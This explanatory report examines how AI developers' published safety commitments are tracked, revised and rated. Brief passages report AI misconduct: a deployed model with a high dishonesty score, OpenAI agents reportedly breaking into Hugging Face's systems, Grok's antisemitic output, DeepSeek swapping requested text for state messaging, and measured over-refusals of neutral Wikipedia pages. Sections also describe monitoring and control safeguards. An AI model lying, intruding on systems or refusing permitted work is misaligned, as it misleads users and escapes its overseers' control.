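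Google can plausibly argue that its timing did not breach the White House commitments, because the passages that Wang and colleagues quote require a company to report its safety evaluations but do not say within how many days. The "experimental" label is a weaker defence, since anyone could use the model and people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. Readers who think a safety report should help people decide whether to use a model will consider the 22-day delay a breach, while those who ask only for a report will not.

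Critics also objected to the card's content. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six-page document "meager". Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told reporters that it gave too little information for anyone to verify Google's commitments, according to Dataconomy (2025).

Outside testing was also in dispute. Under the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. On 28 April Google added a mention of "third party external testers" to the card without naming them. In the background notes to an open letter, PauseAI called this an explicit violation, because Google had not said whether governments were involved even when reporters asked. It said that Google, by publishing late, had broken only the spirit of the promise to assess risks. In August, five months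 after the release, British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust. Fortune (2025) reported that Google responded by naming the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as one of the testers. Google also told *Time* that it had shared the model with the institute only after 25 March, so the institute could not have influenced the decision to release it.

Google's longer technical report appeared in late June. The case does not affect Google's score on the White House list, because Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in December 2024. They gave Google the point for reporting safety evaluations because it had done so for an earlier model.

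### Whether companies follow what they publish

A published framework fulfils the duty to publish one. Finding out whether the company follows it takes evidence about particular models.

xAI said in its August 2025 framework that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model for writing code. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit.

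In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" ability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this should have triggered safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who write about AI safety, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. No independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released.

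Outsiders could tell that xAI had exceeded its own limit because it had set the limit as a number and then published a MASK score above it. If xAI had only promised not to deploy dishonest models, or had not published the score, they would have had nothing to compare.

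## How do trackers detect a change to a published policy?

A company can rewrite a web page and leave no trace of the old text, so outsiders need a copy saved before the edit. Change trackers routinely save such copies.

### From a list of pages to a logged change

A careful tracker works roughly as follows.

1. The operators list the documents they want to watch and the web address of each one.
2. Software visits each address on a schedule and saves a dated copy.
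3. The software strips out menus, banners and layout, so that a redesigned website does not look like a new policy.
4. A comparison program lines up the latest text with the previous one and marks every word that the company added or removed. Programmers use the same kind of tool to see how code has changed.
5. The software or its operators discard trivial differences, such as a corrected spelling or a new date at the top of the page.
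6. A person reads what is left and judges whether the company now promises or forbids something different.
7. That person looks for an announcement, for example on the company's blog, in its release notes or in emails to customers.

The length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Deleting the word "not" can reverse a rule, while rewriting whole paragraphs for clarity may leave the rules unchanged. When a company moves a paragraph, comparison programs usually mark one deletion and one addition, and a hurried reader may report only the deletion.

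The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library independent of AI developers and trackers, saves dated copies of public web pages in its Wayback Machine. Anyone who doubts a tracker's "before" text can look for an archived copy from the same period. But the archive saves pages at irregular intervals, so its copies may show only that a page changed between two dates.

### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" uses

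On 10 January 2024 OpenAI published a new version of its usage policies. Two days later, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI had removed an explicit ban on military uses. The change had mostly gone unnoticed until then, according to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*. The Decoder, a technology news site, published screenshots of the old and new versions.

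| Subject | Before 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Do not "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | "weapons development" given as an example | "develop or use weapons" given as an example |
| Armed forces | "military and warfare" given as an example | No explicit mention |

A comparison program would have marked the three deleted words, along with much of the rest of the page, because OpenAI had rewritten the whole document. The deletion would have been easy to overlook among so many changes. A tracker could reduce this risk by listing terms that no longer appear anywhere in a document, such as "warfare" here.

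OpenAI announced the rewrite. Army Technology, a defence trade publication, quoted it as saying it had made the policies "more readable" and added guidance for particular services. OpenAI did not announce that it had removed the military ban. The Intercept and Palazzolo both wrote that OpenAI had acted "quietly", which is fair for the ban's removal but not for the rewrite as a whole.

Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, and gave "Don't harm others" as an example. He declined to say whether that principle ruled out all military use, but said nobody, including the military, could use OpenAI's technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or breach a computer system's security.

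In a later email, which The Intercept added to its article on 16 January, Felix said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including creating cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He said the new policy was partly intended to allow discussions about such work. His answer is good evidence that the edit changed the substance of the policy, since OpenAI would not have needed new wording if the old wording had allowed the work. It is also a defensible reason for the edit, because a ban on everything military would cover defensive software as well as weapons.

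The Intercept asked outside experts to review the two versions. Heidy Khlaaf of the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits thought OpenAI had replaced a clear prohibition with an emphasis on flexibility and compliance with the law. Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University, thought the narrower focus on weapons could let OpenAI support military operations that did not directly involve developing weapons.

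The practical effect was harder to judge. Comparing the two texts shows what OpenAI stopped forbidding, but not whether it had ever turned away a military customer. In 2023, OpenAI declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the old ban.

### What the main trackers cover

Gallagher sorts the cases she takes from the Midas Project's Watchtower, which covers the major AI companies, by whether the company evaded, ignored or changed its safety rules. She discusses four companies, and only Anthropic's case depended on a changed document. Finding the problems at OpenAI, Google and xAI required someone to compare a model's release or test results with the company's framework, which text-comparison software cannot do. Watchtower has a longer analysis of each case.

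The Midas Project, which runs Watchtower, decides which changes matter. It also campaigns, and describes itself as a watchdog that raises awareness about corner-cutting and advocates responsible development. Its staff may therefore be quicker to notice a weakened promise than a strengthened one.

Open Terms Archive tracks the rules that companies set for their users. Its generative AI collection covers the English versions of 56 documents from 12 services, as they apply in the European Union. A server in Bremen has saved them twice a day since 11 November 2025. Researchers at the University of Bremen reuse the data in a long-term archive of platform policies.

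Companies can publish different terms for different countries, so a change made only for American users might not appear in the collection because of its regional limit. Because the collection started late, it has no copies from the time of OpenAI's January 2024 edit.

METR's list of safety frameworks gives the date each was first published and, if the company has revised it, the date of the latest update. On the early 2025 list, only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had an update date. An update date shows that the text has changed, but readers have to find the old version and compare the two themselves.

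Anthropic's system prompts are easier to compare because the company keeps the old versions online. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison compared the prompts for two successive models in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026). He had an AI coding tool split Anthropic's published page into one file per model and load the files into Git, a program that records the history of a set of files. The tool gave each version its publication date, and Git could then show the differences between any two versions.

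Anthropic had added a section on disordered eating and greatly expanded its instructions on child safety. It had also told the model to respect a user's wish to end a conversation. The removals included a statement that Donald Trump was the current American president. Willison explained that the older model's training data ended too early for it to know this reliably, while the newer model's data ran to January 2026. Someone who saw only the deletion might have suspected a political motive.

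Willison called Anthropic the only major AI company to publish the system prompts for its chat products, although xAI had published prompts for its Grok chatbot on GitHub in 2025.

### How trackers go wrong

**Cosmetic edits can look like substantive cuts.** ConductAtlas' *The June Privacy Rewrite*, an account of OpenAI's privacy policy in June 2026, says in a heading that advertising controls "disappear". The text below the heading reports only that OpenAI removed its description of the settings that users of its Free and Go plans could adjust. A company can delete a description while keeping the settings, and the only way to tell is to check the product itself.

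Readers can miss an important change if an automatic label rates its severity as low. By August 2026, ConductAtlas' *Recent policy changes* (2026) covered 844 documents from 352 organisations, but its list shows only changes of medium or high severity unless the reader asks for the rest. One label may also cover very different edits. On 22 August, the service gave a single "medium" label to a new privacy policy from Ramp, a financial technology company. Ramp had added a section on automated decisions, which could affect its customers, and replaced the term "Personal Information" with "Personal Data".

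**A missing page may only have moved.** When a company reorganises its website, a tracker checking the old address finds nothing or an unrelated page. Open Terms Archive invites volunteers to "restore failing terms", which suggests that its software regularly loses track of documents. Before reporting a deletion, a tracker's operators need to search the rest of the company's site for the same sentences.

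Even a real deletion does not prove that a company has dropped a promise. In early 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed several White House pledges from its website (OODA Loop, *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*), but co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them (People of Color in Tech, *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website*, 2025).

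**Trackers can miss edits made between two snapshots.** ConductAtlas counted four revisions to OpenAI's privacy policy between 6 and 12 June 2026. A tracker that saved the page once a week would probably have recorded them as one change. If OpenAI had added a sentence and removed it before the next snapshot, the tracker would have missed both edits. Open Terms Archive saves pages twice a day, which leaves much shorter gaps.

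**Some documents are never public.** In July 2025 Grok began producing antisemitic messages. In *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison first guessed that the cause was the prompt xAI had published, which included a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI then blamed different instructions, such as one describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Those words appeared nowhere in the published history. Willison thought xAI should update its public collection of prompts automatically, since its manual process had clearly failed.

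Anthropic's published prompts are incomplete too. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, the version used in some chats with web search turned off. It also doesn't publish the descriptions of the tools that Claude can use. Willison obtained a list of 23 tools by asking Claude to copy out its instructions, but a model can misreport its instructions. He also found that GPT-5 knew the current date when he used it through OpenAI's API without supplying one, which he took as a sign that OpenAI adds hidden instructions.

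A company may also publish a new document without changing the old one, as Anthropic did when it wrote a separate, thinner framework to comply with California's law. A tracker that only checks pages already on its list will miss the new document until someone adds it.

### AI Watchman: testing the model instead of the text

To test what models refuse to discuss, Dai and colleagues gave AI Watchman 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 English Wikipedia pages on these topics and machine-translated them into Chinese. Because Wikipedia's tone is neutral, a refusal is more likely to be a reaction to a page's subject than to its wording. The researchers fixed the version of each page, so later edits cannot affect the results.

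Every two weeks, the system prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page, and DeepSeek gets the pages in both languages. It identifies refusals from error codes and from phrases such as "I can't repeat", which the researchers collected by reading each model's first set of responses. Once a week, it also sends the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter that flags harmful text.

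The table gives the results from summer 2025. Inconsistent pages are those that a system refused in some rounds and accepted in others.

| System | Refusal rate, all pages | Refusal rate, sensitive Chinese topics | Inconsistent pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 173 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 62 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% | 92 |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% | 7 |
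| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | 3 |

OpenAI had said that GPT-5 would refuse less than earlier models, and Dai and colleagues interpret its lower refusal rate as confirmation. The stated reasons for the refusals make this less clear. Page length was the reason given for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Excluding those refusals, each model refused between 1.1% and 1.2% of the pages. The researchers doubt that length was the real reason, because GPT-4.1 had repeated many longer pages. If it was, most of the measured drop comes from GPT-5 refusing long texts less often, rather than from fewer refusals over sensitive subjects.

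They also found two changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint did not become stricter. With only about ten pages per topic, the rise amounts to roughly four more refusals. GPT-4.1 was also the least consistent system, and the researchers did not report repeated tests of these pages, so chance could account for part of the rise.

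The evidence on abortion is stronger. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the abortion pages to refusing two (20%). The following week, GPT-4.1's refusal rate reached 30%. The researchers then sent GPT-4.1 individual pages 100 times each. It explicitly refused "Abortion", a page it had newly begun refusing, 88 times and failed to repeat it properly the other 12. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control page.

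If GPT-4.1 refuses a page 88% of the time, a single test would miss the refusal about one time in eight, so the earlier acceptances were probably not all luck. But the repeated runs also showed that the regular rounds can miss a page the model usually refuses. GPT-4.1 refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times out of 100, although the regular rounds had never recorded a refusal for that page.

Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased, though they can only speculate about the cause. Texas legislators passed a bill on 3 September that allowed lawsuits against distributors of abortion medication, but the researchers found nothing connecting it to OpenAI's models.

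AI Watchman counts only explicit refusals, which makes some changes hard to interpret. In February 2025 DeepSeek refused to repeat text about Taiwan. In April it responded with different text, calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman would count this as one fewer refusal, although the user still did not get the text. GPT-5 often offers a summary or an edited version instead, and OpenAI is deliberately moving its models away from flat refusals. The researchers built classifiers to find such answers but left them out of the regular system because checking the results by hand took too long.

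Weekly tests of the three models would cost an estimated $11,180 to $14,300 a year in fees to OpenAI and DeepSeek. Repeating every query often enough to give each result a margin of error could cost a hundred times as much.

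## Which safety commitments have been rewritten, and was it announced?

Since the start of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each withdrawn or loosened at least one public safety commitment. They usually announced the revised document, but in several cases they left a significant change out of the announcement.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework it had published in December 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

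That comparison makes the change look larger than it was, because OpenAI had also changed what it rated. It used to rate a model's risk after adding safeguards. Under the new *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it rates what the model can do without safeguards, then requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The same model could therefore be "medium" on the old scale and "High" on the new one.

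The new rule is vaguer, though, because OpenAI does not say how much protection is sufficient. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. He called the new framework "clearly better" than the old one but "totally inadequate", especially for the risk of misaligned models.

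OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. That last condition requires little if the competitor has almost no safeguards, so the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself, matters most.

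The third change was to stop tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people's views on a large scale. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which covers only mass casualties or huge economic losses. It said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. Zvi Mowshowitz rejected OpenAI's argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI has since published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its regulatory obligations, and that document covers "harmful manipulation".

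OpenAI described the competitor clause and the removal of persuasion in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), but did not mention a change to how it tests models. In 2023 it had promised to test versions of a model that it had fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular kind of misuse. In the new framework, fine-tuning appears only as an example of what OpenAI might do before releasing a model's weights. The closest entry in the framework's 12-item change log is about providing "more detail" on how OpenAI draws out a model's abilities.

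Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the change log left out the narrower test, though he welcomed OpenAI's decision to update the framework at all. OpenAI has a reasonable case for the narrower test, since most people who misuse a model through its website cannot retrain it, but it did not make that case publicly.

Even OpenAI's staff may have struggled to keep track of its commitments. A former employee "could never really tell what we had promised" or whether the company had done it, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

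### What OpenAI did when a model reached "Critical"

"Critical" is the higher of the framework's two capability thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's rule was to "halt further development" of such a model until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The framework gave examples of safeguards for the High threshold but none for Critical. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

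On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

Eleven days later OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then it was also dealing with an incident in which its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite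 was already under way.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it said that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release under the existing framework. The post still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

Whether OpenAI kept its rule depends on what counts as specifying a safeguard. Its August posts had described new controls, including stronger isolation of its test systems and monitors that alert staff to suspicious activity. If those descriptions count as a Critical standard, OpenAI was free to continue. But it wrote that standard while it was deciding what to do with Astra, so nobody outside the company could have known beforehand what standard the model would have to meet.

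No third version of the framework had clearly appeared by late November 2026, but OpenAI did revise other documents. On 29 October it reorganised its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave, around five values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. On 18 November it published safeguards for the research, internal use and public release stages. OpenAI now trains models in environments without internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). It is unclear whether these rules replace any part of the framework.

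### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, spring 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. ASL-3 applies to models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and it includes a security standard against theft of the model.

Until May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded only one kind of insider from the threats it covered, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. In version 2.2, effective on 14 May, Anthropic excluded both "sophisticated insiders" and "state-compromised insiders". Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

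Anthropic explained its reasons for the change in a changelog, reprinted in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). One danger ASL-3 addresses is that many people could use a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, than through theft, and added that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. The other danger is a model that speeds up AI research, where Anthropic was more worried about sabotage by the model itself than about theft.

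The argument is plausible if an employee steals a model and keeps it. It is weaker if the thief publishes the weights, because anyone could then remove the safeguards. Anthropic also cited no evidence that had emerged since it last revised the policy, six weeks earlier.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out the change just after the launch, criticised its timing and called it a quiet weakening. That is only partly fair, because Anthropic had listed the new version on its public updates page with a redline, a copy that marks every edit. But Anthropic described the change there as "a minor revision" to a footnote, although the footnote determined which attackers the new model's security had to stop.

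A change Anthropic made in March 2025 got less attention. It had promised to define the tests for the next safety level before developing models at the current one. In version 2.1, effective 31 March, it dropped that promise because its capability thresholds did not fall neatly into levels, and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The changelog covers both the old promise and the new one, but the summary on the updates page covers only the new one. Without the revision, Anthropic would have had to define the tests for ASL-4 before developing Claude Opus 4.

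### Anthropic's pause commitment, February 2026

Anthropic wrote in its original policy of September 2023, as quoted by PC Gamer, that the safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. This commitment did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic said it was keeping the commitment when it rewrote the policy in October 2024.

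Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026, has two sets of measures. One contains the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever other developers do, including protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The other is a more demanding set that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

A limited version of the pause commitment survives in an appendix. Anthropic will delay development or deployment in two situations:

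- It has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will delay until it can strongly argue that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses the lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument. It will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither situation covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is when a pause would set Anthropic back the most. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would not qualify for that reason alone. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

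Anthropic published its reasons the same day in a post on the new version. First, tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is low but doesn't show that it is high. Second, governments had acted slowly on safety. Third, a single company might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards that later levels would require. Anthropic cited RAND, an American research organisation, which had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

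Anthropic also argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor, an executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's post does not contain the word "pause". Readers could infer from it that the old commitment had been dropped, and Anthropic confirmed this when *Business Insider* asked. Firstpost quotes Anthropic as saying it would "no longer abide by" the commitment. Anthropic published redlines for the smaller updates before and after version 3.0, but not for version 3.0 itself. A redline would have been hard to read because Anthropic had rewritten almost everything.

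Critics disagreed about how serious the change was. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some now considered all such commitments worthless. He asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. The Centre for the Governance of AI was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to promises a company would not keep, but feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse.

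The new policy also adds some duties. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models. For its most capable models, it must get an outside review if the public version of the report leaves out important information. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, the power to request further reviews.

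Also in April, in response to readers' comments, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. This added nothing to the commitment, since any company can choose to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective on 8 July, was the fifth version of the policy in less than five months.

### Did four companies weaken their pause commitments?

The Future of Life Institute reported in its Summer 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers described a "moving goalpost". The companies' texts support the claim to different degrees.

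**Anthropic** clearly did so. It used to promise a pause whatever its competitors did and now promises a delay in only two situations.

**OpenAI** still has the rule on halting development at the Critical threshold in its framework, but the competitor clause has weakened the commitment since April 2025 by letting the company reduce the safeguards it requires, even for Critical models. The institute graded the companies before Astra tested the rule.

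By February 2025, **Google DeepMind** had made its commitments depend on other companies' conduct, a year before Anthropic made a comparable change. The institute asks Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" on pauses.

**Meta** is the weakest case of a retreat. Its first framework, from 2025, promised to stop only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Because that promise was limited from the start, Meta has retreated only if it has since limited it further. The institute's summary gives no example of this, and its recommendations to Meta do not mention pauses.

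These texts all concern a company pausing alone. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But the institute points out that each proposal requires several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. Nobody offered to pause first, and the companies did not define what would start or end a pause.

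OpenAI slowed down on its own that August, so a company may still pause after weakening its promise. But a weaker promise lets the company decide whether to pause and for how long.

### Pledges outside the safety frameworks

In 2018, Google published AI Principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025, it published new principles without the list. In them, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Bloomberg and *The Washington Post* reported the deletion the same day.

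Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, introduced the new principles in a blog post. They wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. They did not mention that Google had dropped its pledge on weapons. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the company would now probably work on technology that can kill people.

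The reason Hassabis and Manyika gave is at least relevant to military work, so readers who noticed Google's deletion could guess its purpose. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

Anthropic removed several White House pledges from its website in March 2025 without announcing it. The pledges were a joint commitment by several companies, and Anthropic could not cancel its part by deleting a web page. The promise probably did not change, since the company said it still meant to honour it, but the public lost a convenient statement of what Anthropic had promised.

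### Announced and unannounced changes

The table sorts these changes by how the company told the public.

| How the company told the public | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Announced with reasons | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker ones | April 2025 |
| Announced with reasons | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion in its framework | April 2025 |
| Announced with reasons, as "minor" | Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security | May 2025 |
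| Announced with reasons | Anthropic limits its pause commitment to two situations | February 2026 |
| Announced, with this change left unmentioned | Google drops its pledge on weapons | February 2025 |
| Announced, with this change missing from the web summary | Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests in advance | March 2025 |
| Announced, with this change left unmentioned | OpenAI narrows its testing of fine-tuned models | April 2025 |
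| Unannounced | Anthropic removes White House pledges from its website | March 2025 |

OpenAI's removal of its military ban in January 2024 belongs with the changes left unmentioned.

Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment was the largest, and it came with the fullest explanation. The changes that companies did not mention were mostly narrower and were usually part of a larger rewrite.

The table lists only one entirely unannounced change, but there have probably been more. Outsiders know about the changes in the table because someone compared the texts, and few people compare every version of every policy.

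### When may a promise change?

Developers argue that safety policies must change as they learn more, and some of their revisions support this. In 2023 Anthropic planned to require stricter safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive without human help. It later concluded that the abilities it had in mind were not dangerous enough to require those safeguards, and changed the threshold so that reaching it would prompt further tests. OpenAI concluded that repeating its capability tests on the protected model was the wrong way to measure safeguards. A company that could never revise its framework would have to keep using tests it knew were poor.

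Critics reply that a promise does not bind a company that can revise it when it comes due, and the timing of several changes supports them. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new policy it published that day allowed six months because, Anthropic said, the shorter interval led to rushed work. The insider exclusion took effect eight days before the launch of the first ASL-3 model. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and it published version 3.0 two weeks later.

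A company learns most about a threshold when its models get close to it, so even honest revisions would cluster there, and suspicious timing doesn't prove bad faith. Anthropic says it chose to rewrite the policy before its models reached the higher levels rather than define those levels in a way that would make them easy to pass.

A company's stated reasons are a better guide than the timing for judging a change to its commitments. New evidence that a danger is smaller than expected is a good reason to loosen a safeguard against it, but evidence that the safeguard is expensive, or that competitors don't use it, doesn't make the danger any smaller. Anthropic's reasons for the insider exclusion were about the danger. Of its three reasons for version 3.0, the first was about the difficulty of measuring danger, and the other two were about politics and what one company can do alone.

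Anthropic writes that it recognised in 2023 that some later safeguards might be impossible without help from others, and that it hoped governments would provide that help. They did not, but critics can fairly say that a unilateral promise is meant for that situation. Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful companies may well be right, but it was about as strong in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

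Anthropic's own record suggests that binding rules work. The company says its old policy made it treat safeguards as a requirement for launching models, which led it to build better filters for dangerous biological content. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced some of those requirements with a published roadmap of goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". By early April the company had met two of the goals, though one was only to launch some research projects.

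Anthropic and OpenAI can each change their safety frameworks without outside permission. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes and the company's leadership decides. Neither company has promised a fixed notice period, which would give outsiders time to object before the company released a model under a looser rule, and would still let the company respond to new evidence.

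## Do the ratings agree, and what does a score measure?

The ratings agree fairly well on which of the largest developers do best and worst, and less well on the order in between. They agree partly because the raters read many of the same company documents and sometimes use each other's work. Few companies can be compared. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, SaferAI's December 2025 study and the December 2025 AI Safety Index scored 20 companies between them, but only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI appear in all three.

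### Four scoring methods

| | Transparency Index | SaferAI ratings | AI Safety Index | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Disclosure about a company and its flagship model | Text of safety frameworks | Conduct, policies and public positions | Safety practices with public evidence |
| Scale | 0 to 100 points | 0 to 100% | Letter grades, F to A+ | 0 to 100% |
| Who judges | Two researchers, independently, for each indicator | SaferAI's own researchers | Outside reviewers, seven in July 2026 | Stein-Perlman |
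| Weighting | Every indicator counts equally | Fixed by SaferAI; each dimension is a quarter of the total | Reviewers choose within a domain; domains count equally | Fixed by Stein-Perlman |
| Right of reply | Companies answer draft scores | No reply stage in the published procedure | Questionnaire before grading | Informal, through public comments |
| Funding and ties | University project; Stanford's centre has partnerships with IBM and Google | Nonprofit; helped write G42's framework | Nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy | Unfunded and unaffiliated |

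The scales cannot be converted into one another. In 2025 Anthropic got 46 points, 35%, a C+ and 27% from these four projects. The difference between a C+, which sounds like a pass, and SaferAI's 35%, which it called "weak", mostly reflects what each rater considers full marks. SaferAI, for example, takes its standard from aviation, nuclear power and banking. Only the order of the companies is therefore worth comparing.

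### Three rankings of five companies

The table ranks the five companies and gives the score behind each rank. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rate Google DeepMind, while the Transparency Index covers Google as a whole.

| Company | Transparency Index 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (46) | 1 (35%) | 1 (2.67) |
| OpenAI | 3 (35) | 2 (33%) | 2 (2.31) |
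| Google | 2 (41) | 4 (20%) | 3 (2.08) |
| Meta | 4 (31) | 3 (22%) | 5 (1.10) |
| xAI | 5 (14) | 5 (18%) | 4 (1.17) |

The three raters agree on which company is ahead in seven of the ten possible pairs among the five companies. They disagree on Google versus OpenAI, Google versus Meta, and Meta versus xAI.

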